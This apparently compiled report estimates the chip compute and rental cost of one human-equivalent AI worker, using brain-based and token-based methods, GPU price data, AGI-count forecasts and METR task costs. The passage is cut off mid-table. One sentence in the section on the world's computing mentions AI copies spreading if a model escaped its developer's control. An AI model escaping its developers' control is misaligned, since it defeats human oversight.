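# How Much Computing Power It Takes to Run One Human-Equivalent AI Worker

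## What a worker-hour of AI labour is and how computing power is priced

An AI system that does office work runs on chips, and every hour of that work takes some amount of computing. Estimates of how much computing does the work of one person, and what it costs to rent, help people forecast wages or work out how many AI workers the world's data centres could hold. Researchers make these estimates in two ways. Brain-based estimates set the computing needed for one worker equal to the amount thought sufficient to match a human brain. For token-based estimates, researchers count the text that an AI system already in use reads and writes on a job that takes a human a known amount of time, then multiply by the computing, or the price, per unit of text. The two methods rely on almost entirely separate evidence, neuroscience for the first and usage records for the second.

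### Units of computing

Inference means running a trained model to do work, as opposed to training it. The computation a job takes is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, for every parameter it uses. Parameters are the numerical weights set during training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, called the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, the same as a model with 100 billion parameters that uses them all.

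Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number occupies 16 binary digits, and about 2 × 10^15 at 8-bit precision, where the numbers are coarser. Many models run at 8 bits with little loss of quality, so a FLOP/s figure without its precision is ambiguous by a factor of two. The research organisation Epoch AI states the capacity of whole companies in H100-equivalents, as in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so that different chips can be added together. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU.

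These are peak figures, and no chip sustains its peak. Utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s that does useful work, is often well under half while a model writes text, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Raw arithmetic can therefore be a misleading measure of AI work. In November 2026, Epoch AI also found that capacity for agentic inference, where models work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak arithmetic was therefore delivering nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

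### What counts as human-equivalent

The phrase "human-equivalent" has at least three meanings, and the number of AI workers a given set of hardware can run can vary widely depending on which one an author uses.

In its most demanding sense, "human-equivalent" describes a machine that can do everything a brain does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this sense when he estimated, from evidence about neurons and synapses, that 10^15 FLOP/s can match a brain. Such an estimate covers only the hardware that would be enough if someone had the right software, and nobody can check it by observing an existing AI system.

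Token-based estimates use a narrower sense, the output of one worker on tasks that the AI can already do. This restriction is serious because a whole job usually includes other tasks, which the resulting cost per worker-hour doesn't cover. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led its capabilities index.

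The number of workers whose output one running agent can match depends heavily on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that 6.8 million "digital employees" could write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, or 10 to 100 people per agent. For work that consists of clicking through desktop software, the same analysis put agents level with people or behind them. The best agent it cited, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 72.4% for humans, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps per task.

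Other estimates count AI workers by speed of thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could deploy about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, which it equated with 500 words per second. Human speed on that scale is 10 words per second, or about 48,000 tokens an hour, so the million fast copies could also be counted as 50 million at human speed. The essay *counting agis* quotes an estimate that uses the same rate, with some 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel at 10 words per second each. Counting by speed doesn't measure whether a model can do a worker's job. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could write that fast, but 300,000 copies of it could not have replaced 300,000 office workers.

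A person works about eight hours a day, whereas a chip can run for all twenty-four, so two ways of counting AI workers can differ by a factor of three. If a cluster produces 1,000 worker-hours of output every hour, it has 1,000 workers active at any moment, but matching its daily output would take 3,000 employees. Over a full week, 168 hours against 40, the ratio is 4.2. Dollars per worker-hour avoid the problem, since the rent and the work both accrue by the hour, but the convention needs to be stated with any head-count. An agent-workday, meaning eight hours of running time by one AI agent, also needs careful interpretation because it may contain much more or much less than eight hours of human output.

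### From computing to dollars

The brain-based conversion is short:

cost per worker-hour = F / (P × u) × r

F is the FLOP/s needed for one worker, P the peak FLOP/s of one chip, u the utilisation and r the rent of one chip for one hour. F / (P × u) is the number of chips one worker occupies. The formula assumes that a machine with a brain's computing power works at a human's pace, so that one hour of running yields one hour of work.

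The token-based conversion has more terms:

cost per worker-hour = T × 2 × N / (P × u × 3600) × r

T is the number of tokens used per worker-hour and N is the number of active parameters, so T × 2 × N is the total FLOP needed for one hour's worth of human work. P × u × 3600 is the useful FLOP that one chip delivers in an hour (3,600 seconds). Dividing the first by the second gives chip-hours per worker-hour. An hour's worth of human work takes the same number of chip-hours whether the AI finishes it in four minutes or three hours, as long as the token count and utilisation are the same.

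Suppose a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters uses a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour, running on H100s at 16-bit precision and 20% utilisation. The work takes 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP. One chip supplies 10^15 × 0.2 × 3600 = 7.2 × 10^17 useful FLOP per hour, so the job takes about 0.28 chip-hours and costs 78 cents at a rent of $2.80 per chip-hour. Halving the utilisation would double the cost, and moving to 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve it. If the worker were instead defined by thinking speed, at 48,000 tokens an hour, the change in definition alone would cut the cost about twentyfold, to about 4 cents.

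The two formulas can also be put on one scale. Spread over an hour, 2 × 10^17 FLOP averages about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which can be used as F and compared directly with a brain-based figure. In practice, T needs the most care. It includes both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and chips run at much higher utilisation when processing the tokens it reads, so a careful estimate applies the formula to each separately and adds the results.

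### What a chip-hour rents for

On 16 October 2026 H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which used an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, the specialised firms that rent out AI chips. The median advertised rate that week was $3.53, across 36 listings. IntuitionLabs found higher list prices at particular providers in October. They were $3.99 at Lambda and Runpod, and $5.97 for prepaid blocks and $6.88 on demand at Amazon's AWS. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a page by a company that rents out chips, found H100 rates from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour in July.

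Part of the spread comes from how the rental market works. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most rental volume is under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. On-demand sellers set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, letting the share of chips in use vary instead. Posted prices can therefore stay the same while market prices change. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that sells its own price data, treats posted prices as a lagging signal.

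Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. The table gives implied rents for all four chips, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the on-demand list prices of the neocloud Nebius, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The last column gives the rise in rents between January and the autumn. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated this rise from data by the price-index company Ornn, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported it.

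| Chip | Implied rent per hour, 28 November 2026 | Nebius list price per hour, from 1 October 2026 | Rise in rent since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | 35% |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 | 160% |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 | 120% |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 | no figure |

On the implied figures, renters paid 2.3 times as much for an H200 as for an H100, although the two chips have the same peak FLOP/s. A B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak FLOP/s but cost more than three times as much to rent. Renters were evidently paying for memory and for speed on large models as well as for FLOP/s. The size of this premium is uncertain, because Nebius charged only 20% more for the H200 than for the H100. In the formulas, multiplying the H100 rent by the number of H100-equivalents therefore understates the cost of renting a fleet of newer chips.

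Prices for the newer chips were also less settled. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic article about the Chicago exchange operator CME's plans to list computing-power futures, gave Silicon Data's October figures as $2.77 for the H100 and $5.86 for the B200. The H100 figure is close to the other transaction data, but the B200 figure is far below the implied rent of late November. Some large renters were by then getting discounts. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, cited an unnamed executive who said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks, while Ornn's on-demand rate for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had cut its price to smaller customers for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between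 $10 and $12. A range of $6 to $11 for a Blackwell chip-hour covers most of these prices.

The H100 has a longer price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of the firm's composite index, which blends rates from many kinds of provider, along with the middle half of one-year contract prices.

| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contracts, per H100-hour |
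|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite fell by more than half in two years and then went flat. One-year contracts rose from a midpoint of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand H100s sold out in February. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand from AI agents and media generation, and to a jump in memory prices that delayed new servers. Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall because the newer Blackwell chips do the same computing more cheaply. Al Bayan described wider swings, from $8 in early 2024 to under $2 in late 2025, probably because it covered a different mix of rentals.

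All the worked examples below use a rent of $2.80 per H100-hour, as in the invented case above. This is between the October transaction prices of $2.74 and $2.77 and the late-November figure of $2.95. Every cost is proportional to the rent, so a reader who prefers Nebius's $4.50 can multiply the costs by 1.6.

### Rent, owner's cost and API price

Rent is what an outsider pays for a chip-hour. It covers the server, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit, which was large in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large linked racks. At that ratio, a gigawatt would support 480,000 chips, at a capital cost of roughly $79,000 each. With running costs added, that is about $1.70 for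 each hour of the year over a six-year life, or $2.50 over a four-year life. Interest and idle time would raise both figures, and the estimates are rough because the two sources may define a megawatt of capacity differently. Even so, they are far below the B300's rent of $10.85. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) similarly found that, at the rents of early December, a cloud provider recovered the cost of its chips in about nine months.

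The margin is thinner for the H100. Spheron found single cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, not including the server. At $2.80 an hour, a card would have to be rented continuously for 12 to 17 months to earn that back.

While chips are scarce, rent is the better measure of what an AI worker costs, even for a company that owns its chips, because the company could rent them out instead of using them for its own AI workers. If supply caught up with demand, rents might fall toward the owner's cost.

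The API price is what a developer charges outside customers per token. It has to cover the chips and a margin that pays for research and training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, calculated that a company running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) on rented chips at full load pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis reported paying about $5 per million tokens on average for its own use of AI tools early in the year. The ratio between these figures doesn't measure the margin, because the models differ in size and ability. When Ornn adjusted for ability, the cheapest suitable open-weight model cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed one. In the invented case above, where a worker-hour takes a million tokens and 78 cents of chip rent, the same hour would cost $5 at an API price of $5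 per million tokens.

Token prices and chip rents also move independently. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found them heading in opposite directions during 2026, and Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that chip rents rose 20 to 70% over a year in which the cost per token fell. This can happen if each chip-hour yields more tokens, buyers shift to cheaper models or sellers accept thinner margins. The estimated cost of a worker-hour can therefore fall over a year when calculated from API prices but rise when calculated from chip rents with the tokens per chip-hour held fixed. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily price assessments for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 in both dollars per chip-hour and dollars per million output tokens.

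## Hourly costs and worker counts derived from brain estimates

If 10^15 FLOP/s can match a human brain, as Joseph Carlsmith estimated, one H100 running at its full 16-bit speed can do the work of one person. An hour of that work costs $2.80 in chip rental, or $14 if the chip runs at only 20% utilisation. These costs are proportional to the brain estimate, and forecasters have used estimates that differ by up to a factor of a million. Some use them to compare the cost of AI labour with a wage, and others to calculate how many AI workers a developer's chips could run.

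### The chance of a $25 hour by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043. They called such a system transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reached 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary events, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. The lowest probability was 16%, for inference costs falling below $25 an hour per human-equivalent.

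They estimated the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They started from the 10^15 to 10^16 that other forecasters used and multiplied it by about 1,000, because a real neuron does more than an artificial one. In one experiment, researchers needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of one real neuron. They multiplied by another 100 because a neuron fires about once a second on average but can fire about 100 times a second, and in their view it also computes when it doesn't fire.

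For the price, they began with the cheapest cloud rate for an H100 in May 2023, $4.76 an hour, and assumed that a very large operation would pay $2.50. They credited each chip with 10^15 useful FLOP/s. The cost of one worker at the lower brain figure is then:

10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

100,000 × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

Computing at 10^21 FLOP/s costs $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall 10,000-fold from the lower figure of $250,000 or 100,000-fold from the upper one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called for a reduction of at least 100,000-fold in either case, because the $25 also has to cover training the model and, for physical jobs, a robot body. They suggested about $8 an hour each for running the model, training it and the robot body.

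The fall could come from better hardware or from AI that needs less computing than a brain. For hardware, they extrapolated the recent improvement in FLOP/s per dollar, about 27% a year, to a 38-fold gain over fifteen years, leaving five years to mass-produce the chips. They then spread their probability around that figure, giving 2% to no gain, 50% to a 10-fold gain, 40% to 100-fold, 6% to 1,000-fold and 2% to 10,000-fold or more. They said they knew almost nothing about how much computing the software would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more.

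Multiplying each hardware probability by each software probability gives the probabilities of fifty outcomes, and the 16% is the total for those that cost less than $25 an hour.

| Computing one AGI needs | Hardware gain that brings it under $25 an hour | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP/s or less | 10-fold or more | 9.8% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100-fold or more | 4.8% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000-fold or more | 0.8% |
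| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000-fold or more | 0.2% |

Almost two thirds of the total comes from the top row, where an AGI needs no more than a ten-thousandth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower brain figure. They acknowledged this, saying they were more than 99% sure that if AGI at human cost existed by 2043, it would be because it used far less computing than a brain. The total is also sensitive to rounding, because several outcomes come to exactly $25 an hour, such as 10^17 FLOP/s with a 10-fold hardware gain. It is 16% if these count as failures and about 26% if they count as successes.

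With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same method instead gives a cost of $2.50 an hour for one worker on 2023 hardware. That is a tenth of the target, so only the software would have been missing.

On the hardware forecast's 27% annual trend, a dollar should have rented about twice as many FLOP/s in late 2026 as in 2023, but it did not. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, slightly above the $2.50 that the forecast treated as already achievable at scale. A B200 offered a little over twice the peak FLOP/s of an H100 for more than three times the rent. Much of this shortfall reflects scarcity, since owners' costs were far below rents, so the chips themselves may well have kept to the trend.

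Electricity sets a separate limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which costs about 10 cents an hour. An AGI that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would require a million H100s and use $100,000 of electricity an hour, even if the chips were free. They saw less than a 1% chance that cheaper energy would solve this power problem, and the same for more efficient transistors. An AGI that needed 10^15 FLOP/s would run on one H100 and use about 10 cents of electricity an hour.

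### Objections to the 10^20 figure

Critics replied that AI was already doing things that should have been impossible if the brain estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s were right. Their most detailed example was driving, which uses vision, prediction, planning and control, and so might plausibly take 1% of the brain. That would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, but self-driving cars in 2023 ran on about 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times less.

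Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps he and his co-author should revise their estimate, though he was reluctant to. He said they had allowed for about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on either side of the brain figure. Applied to driving, this gives a range of 10^14 to 10^23 FLOP/s, with the actual cars at the very bottom. The cars had also taken more than a decade to develop and were still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar cities, unusual signs and heavy snow. He thought those remaining abilities might require several more orders of magnitude of computing power.

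This defence makes the estimate hard to disprove, because a range nine orders of magnitude wide is compatible with almost any result. If the tasks that AI has learned keep falling at the bottom of the range, its centre is probably too high.

Critics also questioned whether biological complexity implies complex computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had argued that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, wouldn't contain hundreds of proteins if it only stored a number. But a synapse also needs proteins to grow, repair itself and run on very little energy. Reproducing everything a neuron does may take 1,000 artificial neurons even if most of what it does contributes nothing to thought.

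Another objection was that 10^21 floating-point operations per second, the upper figure, would take more power than the brain uses if each operation erases 16 bits. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit), so 10^20 operations per second would take at least about 5 watts and 10^21 about 48 watts, while the whole brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Sanders answered that a multiplication needn't erase 16 bits, because a circuit that keeps one of the two inputs alongside the product can avoid losing information. He is right about the circuit, but this supports the upper figure only if neurons preserve information in a similar way, and there is no obvious reason to think they do.

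Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain figure by one or two orders of magnitude. For example, a neuron that can fire 100 times a second doesn't necessarily transmit 100 useful signals a second, and someone might find a smaller network that imitates a neuron equally well. He calculated that the change would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. This matches the grid of outcomes, where each tenfold reduction moves one more 10% block of probability under the $25 line.

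Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of $25 an hour was for a machine that could do nearly every job, including physical ones, so it can't be used as the price of an hour of office work. For the same reason, the figure isn't refuted by another complaint, that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less.

Many readers also objected to multiplying ten probabilities, because the events tend to happen together. For instance, cheap inference would encourage companies to build more chips. Sanders replied that each probability was already conditional on success at the earlier steps. The dispute matters a good deal for the 0.4% figure and much less for the 16%, although the 16% is calculated as if hardware progress and software efficiency were unrelated.

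### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

A developer that has just trained a human-level model can switch its large fleet of chips to running copies of it. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

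The sum behind such a claim is a division:

copies running for a year = C / (F × 3.15 × 10^7)

C is the total FLOP used in training, F is the FLOP/s needed to run one copy, and 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year. The answer is about 300 million only if C is about 10^16 times F. Training must therefore have used 10^31 FLOP if one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^30 FLOP if one copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so Karnofsky's count requires a training run 50,000 to 500,000 times larger.

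The brain figure alone therefore doesn't determine the number of copies, which depends only on the ratio of training compute to running compute. In one of their training estimates, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supposed that an AGI might learn from about thirty years of experience, as a person does, which comes to roughly 10^30 FLOP at 10^21 FLOP/s. That much computing could therefore run one copy for thirty years, or thirty copies for one year. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered a case with a far higher ratio, where training takes 10^36 FLOP and running takes 10^16 FLOP/s. The training compute could then run about 3 trillion copies for one year.

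Very large populations of AI workers thus depend on AI learning inefficiently. If a model needs vastly more experience than a person to reach the same level, its developer must own an enormous number of chips by the time it succeeds, and can then use them to run an enormous number of copies. If the AI learned as efficiently as a child, the developer would need far fewer chips and would start with a much smaller workforce.

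### Counting AGIs

*Counting AGIs*, a December 2024 essay by Stewart Hunter and Taylor, applies this reasoning year by year, dividing the computing power available to one developer by the computing power needed for one AGI. The essay grew out of a four-week project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety and governance.

They estimated the available computing from Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training run in each year, assuming that each run would last 100 days. A run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would then require chips that together deliver 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. They expected the developer to keep training new models but assumed that it would have about as much computing for inference as for training, so the whole 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s could go to running AGIs.

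Estimating the computing per AGI requires knowing how many tokens a human-equivalent worker processes per second. Davidson's figure of 10 words per second equals 13.3 tokens per second. Average reading speed is 5.3 tokens per second, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of the pace of inner speech is 1.7, and average typing speed is 1.2. The choice among these changes the estimated number of AGIs by up to a factor of eleven. A bigger uncertainty is how much computing each token will take in a future model, for which the analysis uses several assumptions.

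The simplest method assumed that computing per token rises in proportion to training compute. GPT-3 used about 900 billion times as much FLOP in training as it uses per token. If that ratio holds, a model trained on 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP per token, and the developer can run between 7,800 and 90,000 AGIs. Because the developer's computing capacity and the computing per token grow together, the number of AGIs is the same however large the training run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor considered this their least appealing method. The estimate also changes greatly with the model used to set the ratio. The same calculation with GPT-4's training run and parameter count gives 52,000 to 595,000 AGIs, or ten times as many if only a tenth of GPT-4's parameters are active for each token.

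Stewart Hunter and Taylor's most generous assumption was that the cost per token doesn't rise. Aschenbrenner had argued for this by pointing out that GPT-4's API price had fallen below GPT-3's launch price, although GPT-4 was far more capable. From reported user numbers, they estimated that ChatGPT was producing about 9 million tokens per second, which is the output of 675,000 workers at 13.3 tokens per second each. They then scaled the number of workers in proportion to the size of the training run, which gave 125 million in 2027 and 6.1 billion in 2030.

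They also calculated worker counts using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which needs no assumption about tokens. They got 28,000 workers in 2025, 112,000 in 2026, 449,000 in 2027 and 22 million in 2030. With the 10^20 FLOP/s of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the 2030 fleet would run 220 workers.

Finally, they worked from the speed of actual chips. An H100 running GPT-4 was thought to produce about 256 tokens per second, allowing for the time the chip spends fetching data from memory. They expected a 2030 model to have 100 times as many parameters and therefore to run at about 2.6 tokens per second per chip. With the equivalent of 102 million H100s, a developer could run 20 million to 225 million workers. If better memory let chips reach half their theoretical speed instead of 15%, the range would rise to between 65 million and 750 million.

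The table gives the results of the four methods in common units. The FLOP/s per worker is the fleet's total FLOP/s divided by the population, and the rents assume $2.80 per 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Assumption | FLOP/s per worker | Rent per worker-hour | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per token grows in step with training (GPT-3's ratio) | 2.6 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 | $720 to $8,300 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
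| Computing per token stays at GPT-4's level | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1 cent | 6.1 billion |
| One worker equals one brain | 10^15 | $2.80 | 22 million |
| GPT-4's speed on an H100, divided by 100 | 4.5 × 10^14 to 5.2 × 10^15 | $1.30 to $15 | 20 million to 225 million |

The brain figure falls within the range derived from chip speeds mostly by luck. The chip method depends on a guess that the model will have 100 times GPT-4's parameters, and a guess of 10,000 times would have moved the cost to between $130 and $1,500 an hour. Neither method uses observations of an AI doing a person's job.

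A model might need more tokens than a person to do the same work, because it makes mistakes and has to correct them. Stewart Hunter and Taylor accounted for this with a factor they called capabilities per token. If the factor is 0.001, an AI uses a thousand times as many tokens as a person, so the estimated populations fall a thousandfold and the brain-based count for 2030 drops to about 22,000. They had no data for choosing the factor, which token-based estimates are meant to measure.

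A related argument suggests that the first AGIs will be particularly expensive. Models often give better results when developers let them work for longer or run many copies on one problem. The first system that can do everything a person can do will probably rely heavily on these methods and so use much more computing per worker than later versions. Davidson also made this point, and expected the AI workforce to be smaller than the human one at first. If he is right, a worker count that assumes a finished, efficient AGI applies to a later period than the one Stewart Hunter and Taylor had in mind.

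Stewart Hunter and Taylor finally averaged all their estimates across methods and years, which gave 2.8 billion AGIs, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. They also suggested multiplying by 24 to account for machines that run around the clock, several competing developers, and chips moved from training to inference, which raises the 61 million to 1.5 billion. For comparison, they noted that the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The separate results are more useful than the average, which combines incompatible assumptions and a decade of rapid growth and so doesn't describe any particular year.

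### One developer's chips or the world's

The main criticism of *Counting AGIs* was about how much computing would be available to run AGIs. On this view, the developer's own chips matter only for a short time, and the relevant total is most of the world's computing. A company whose AI can do any remote job can turn chip-hours directly into revenue, so it can outbid almost every other user of cloud computing and use its earnings to rent more chips. If two such companies competed for a cloud provider's chips, the chips would end up running AGIs whichever company bid more. Copies could spread even faster if the model were stolen or escaped its developer's control.

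Stewart Hunter and Taylor replied that the short time might be substantial. Long-term contracts would probably tie up some of the computing, and they weren't sure how quickly a developer could get more. They expected few companies to be near the frontier, so rivals would multiply the population only a few times. They also argued that a government pause, or a war that cut off the supply of chips, could keep AI at roughly human level for years. The critic answered that these events would delay the next model but wouldn't stop anyone from running the existing one on existing chips. That seems right, at least for a war, but a government could write a pause that limits use as well as training.

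Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker and full utilisation, those chips could run about 2 million brain-equivalents, about eighteen times the 112,000 that the brain-based method gives for a leading developer in 2026. At 20% utilisation, the total would still be more than three times that 112,000. These figures cover only the hardware.

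### Computing as a limit on wages

Economists need the same conversion between computing and labour when they model growth. In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the amount of computing needed to replicate human work determines the wage for that work. The intuition is that an employer has no reason to pay a person more than identical work from a machine would cost.

At $2.80 per H100-hour, a wage of $25 an hour would rent about nine H100s, which provide 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s at full speed or 1.8 × 10^15 at 20% utilisation. The machine is cheaper than the person if replicating a worker takes less computing than this. Carlsmith's estimate is below the break-even point at either utilisation, but only by a factor of about two at 20%. At full speed, the machine costs $280 an hour if replicating a worker takes 10^17 FLOP/s and $280,000 if it takes 10^20, so competition from AI would put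 no practical limit on wages.

If one H100 could replace a worker who earns $25 an hour, its rent wouldn't stay at $2.80 an hour for long. Companies would compete for chips until the rent approached $25 or the wage fell. The supply of chips is fixed in the short run, so much of the gain would go to their owners, and the number of potential AI workers would be a poor guide to the price of hiring one. As factories produced more chips, rents would fall, and so would the wage for that kind of work.

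A single figure for a whole worker can also be misleading. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which links investment in computing to automation and economic growth, lets the computing needed to run an AI vary from task to task. If half the hours in a job needed 10^14 FLOP/s and the other half needed 10^17, an AI doing the whole job at full speed would cost about $140 an hour on average, almost all of it for the harder half. A person at $25 an hour would be far cheaper. But for each hour of work, the employer could pay 14 cents for the AI to do the easier half and $12.50 for a person to do the rest, about half the cost of using a person alone. AI can therefore take over a large share of paid work while a complete artificial worker is still much too expensive.

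## Tokens and dollars spent on METR's eight-hour research tasks

Stewart Hunter and Taylor had no data on how many tokens an AI needs to do an hour of human work. Researchers can measure this by giving an AI a task on which people have already been timed. If experts take eight hours to do a task and an AI uses 8 million tokens on it, the AI uses a million tokens per worker-hour. This rate is T in the token-based formula.

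METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has timed people on more than a hundred software and research tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the timing method. Software engineers make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Epoch AI uses METR's data in its count of digital workers at OpenAI.

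### Eight hours of research engineering

In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks. In one, the participant speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model as much as possible without changing what the script does. In another, the participant receives a model with scrambled internal data and tries to restore as much of its original performance as possible. In a third, the participant builds a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation. A program scores each result on a continuous scale, such as the running time of the improved script.

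The human experts were told to get the highest score they could in eight hours. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Each agent was a language model connected to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results.

caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes the RE-Bench paper's averages for an eight-hour agent run: about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens, at a cost of about $123. METR paid its human experts about $1,855 on average. That is $15 an hour for the agent and $232 for the person, so the agent cost less than 7% as much.

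These figures come from 2024 models and give the price of an attempt, successful or not. Kwa and colleagues later turned RE-Bench into a pass-or-fail test, where an agent passes if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 11% of the time, and o1 passed 7%. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, passed 40%.

### Why the computing estimate spans a factor of sixty

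Over eight hours, 29.5 million tokens average about 1,000 a second. Output tokens alone average about 17 a second, close to the 13.3 that Davidson assumed for a human-speed thinker. The developers haven't published the sizes of these models. Assuming 100 billion active parameters and 2 FLOP per parameter per token, processing all the tokens would take about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the output alone would take about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

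Almost all of this gap comes from the agent rereading the record of its earlier steps. At each step the model reads the whole record and writes a command, and the scaffold adds the command and its result to the record. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 200,000 tokens, or about 20 million. After 400 steps the record is twice as long and the total input is four times as large, about 80 million tokens, unless the scaffold trims the record to fit the model's limit.

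Most of this rereading needs little new arithmetic, because a server can keep its calculations for earlier tokens in a KV cache and process only the text added since the last step. Counting all tokens would therefore count the same work repeatedly, but counting only output tokens would leave out too much, since the model must still process every file and error message once.

A bill for coding agents gives an idea of the true figure. In *Cost Rollup*, Konrad priced the work of 58 agents and their coordinator at May 2026 rates. They wrote 10.6 million tokens and reread 1,064 million from the cache, about 100 for each token written. Dividing the other charges by their listed prices gives another 51 million tokens of input that the model processed in full. The model fully processed about 5.8 tokens for every token written, counting the written one. At the same ratio, an RE-Bench run would require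 about 2.9 million fully processed tokens.

The table converts the three counts to chip rent at 20% utilisation and $2.80 per H100-hour.

| Tokens counted | Tokens per second | FLOP/s, with 100 billion active parameters | Rent per hour of the task |
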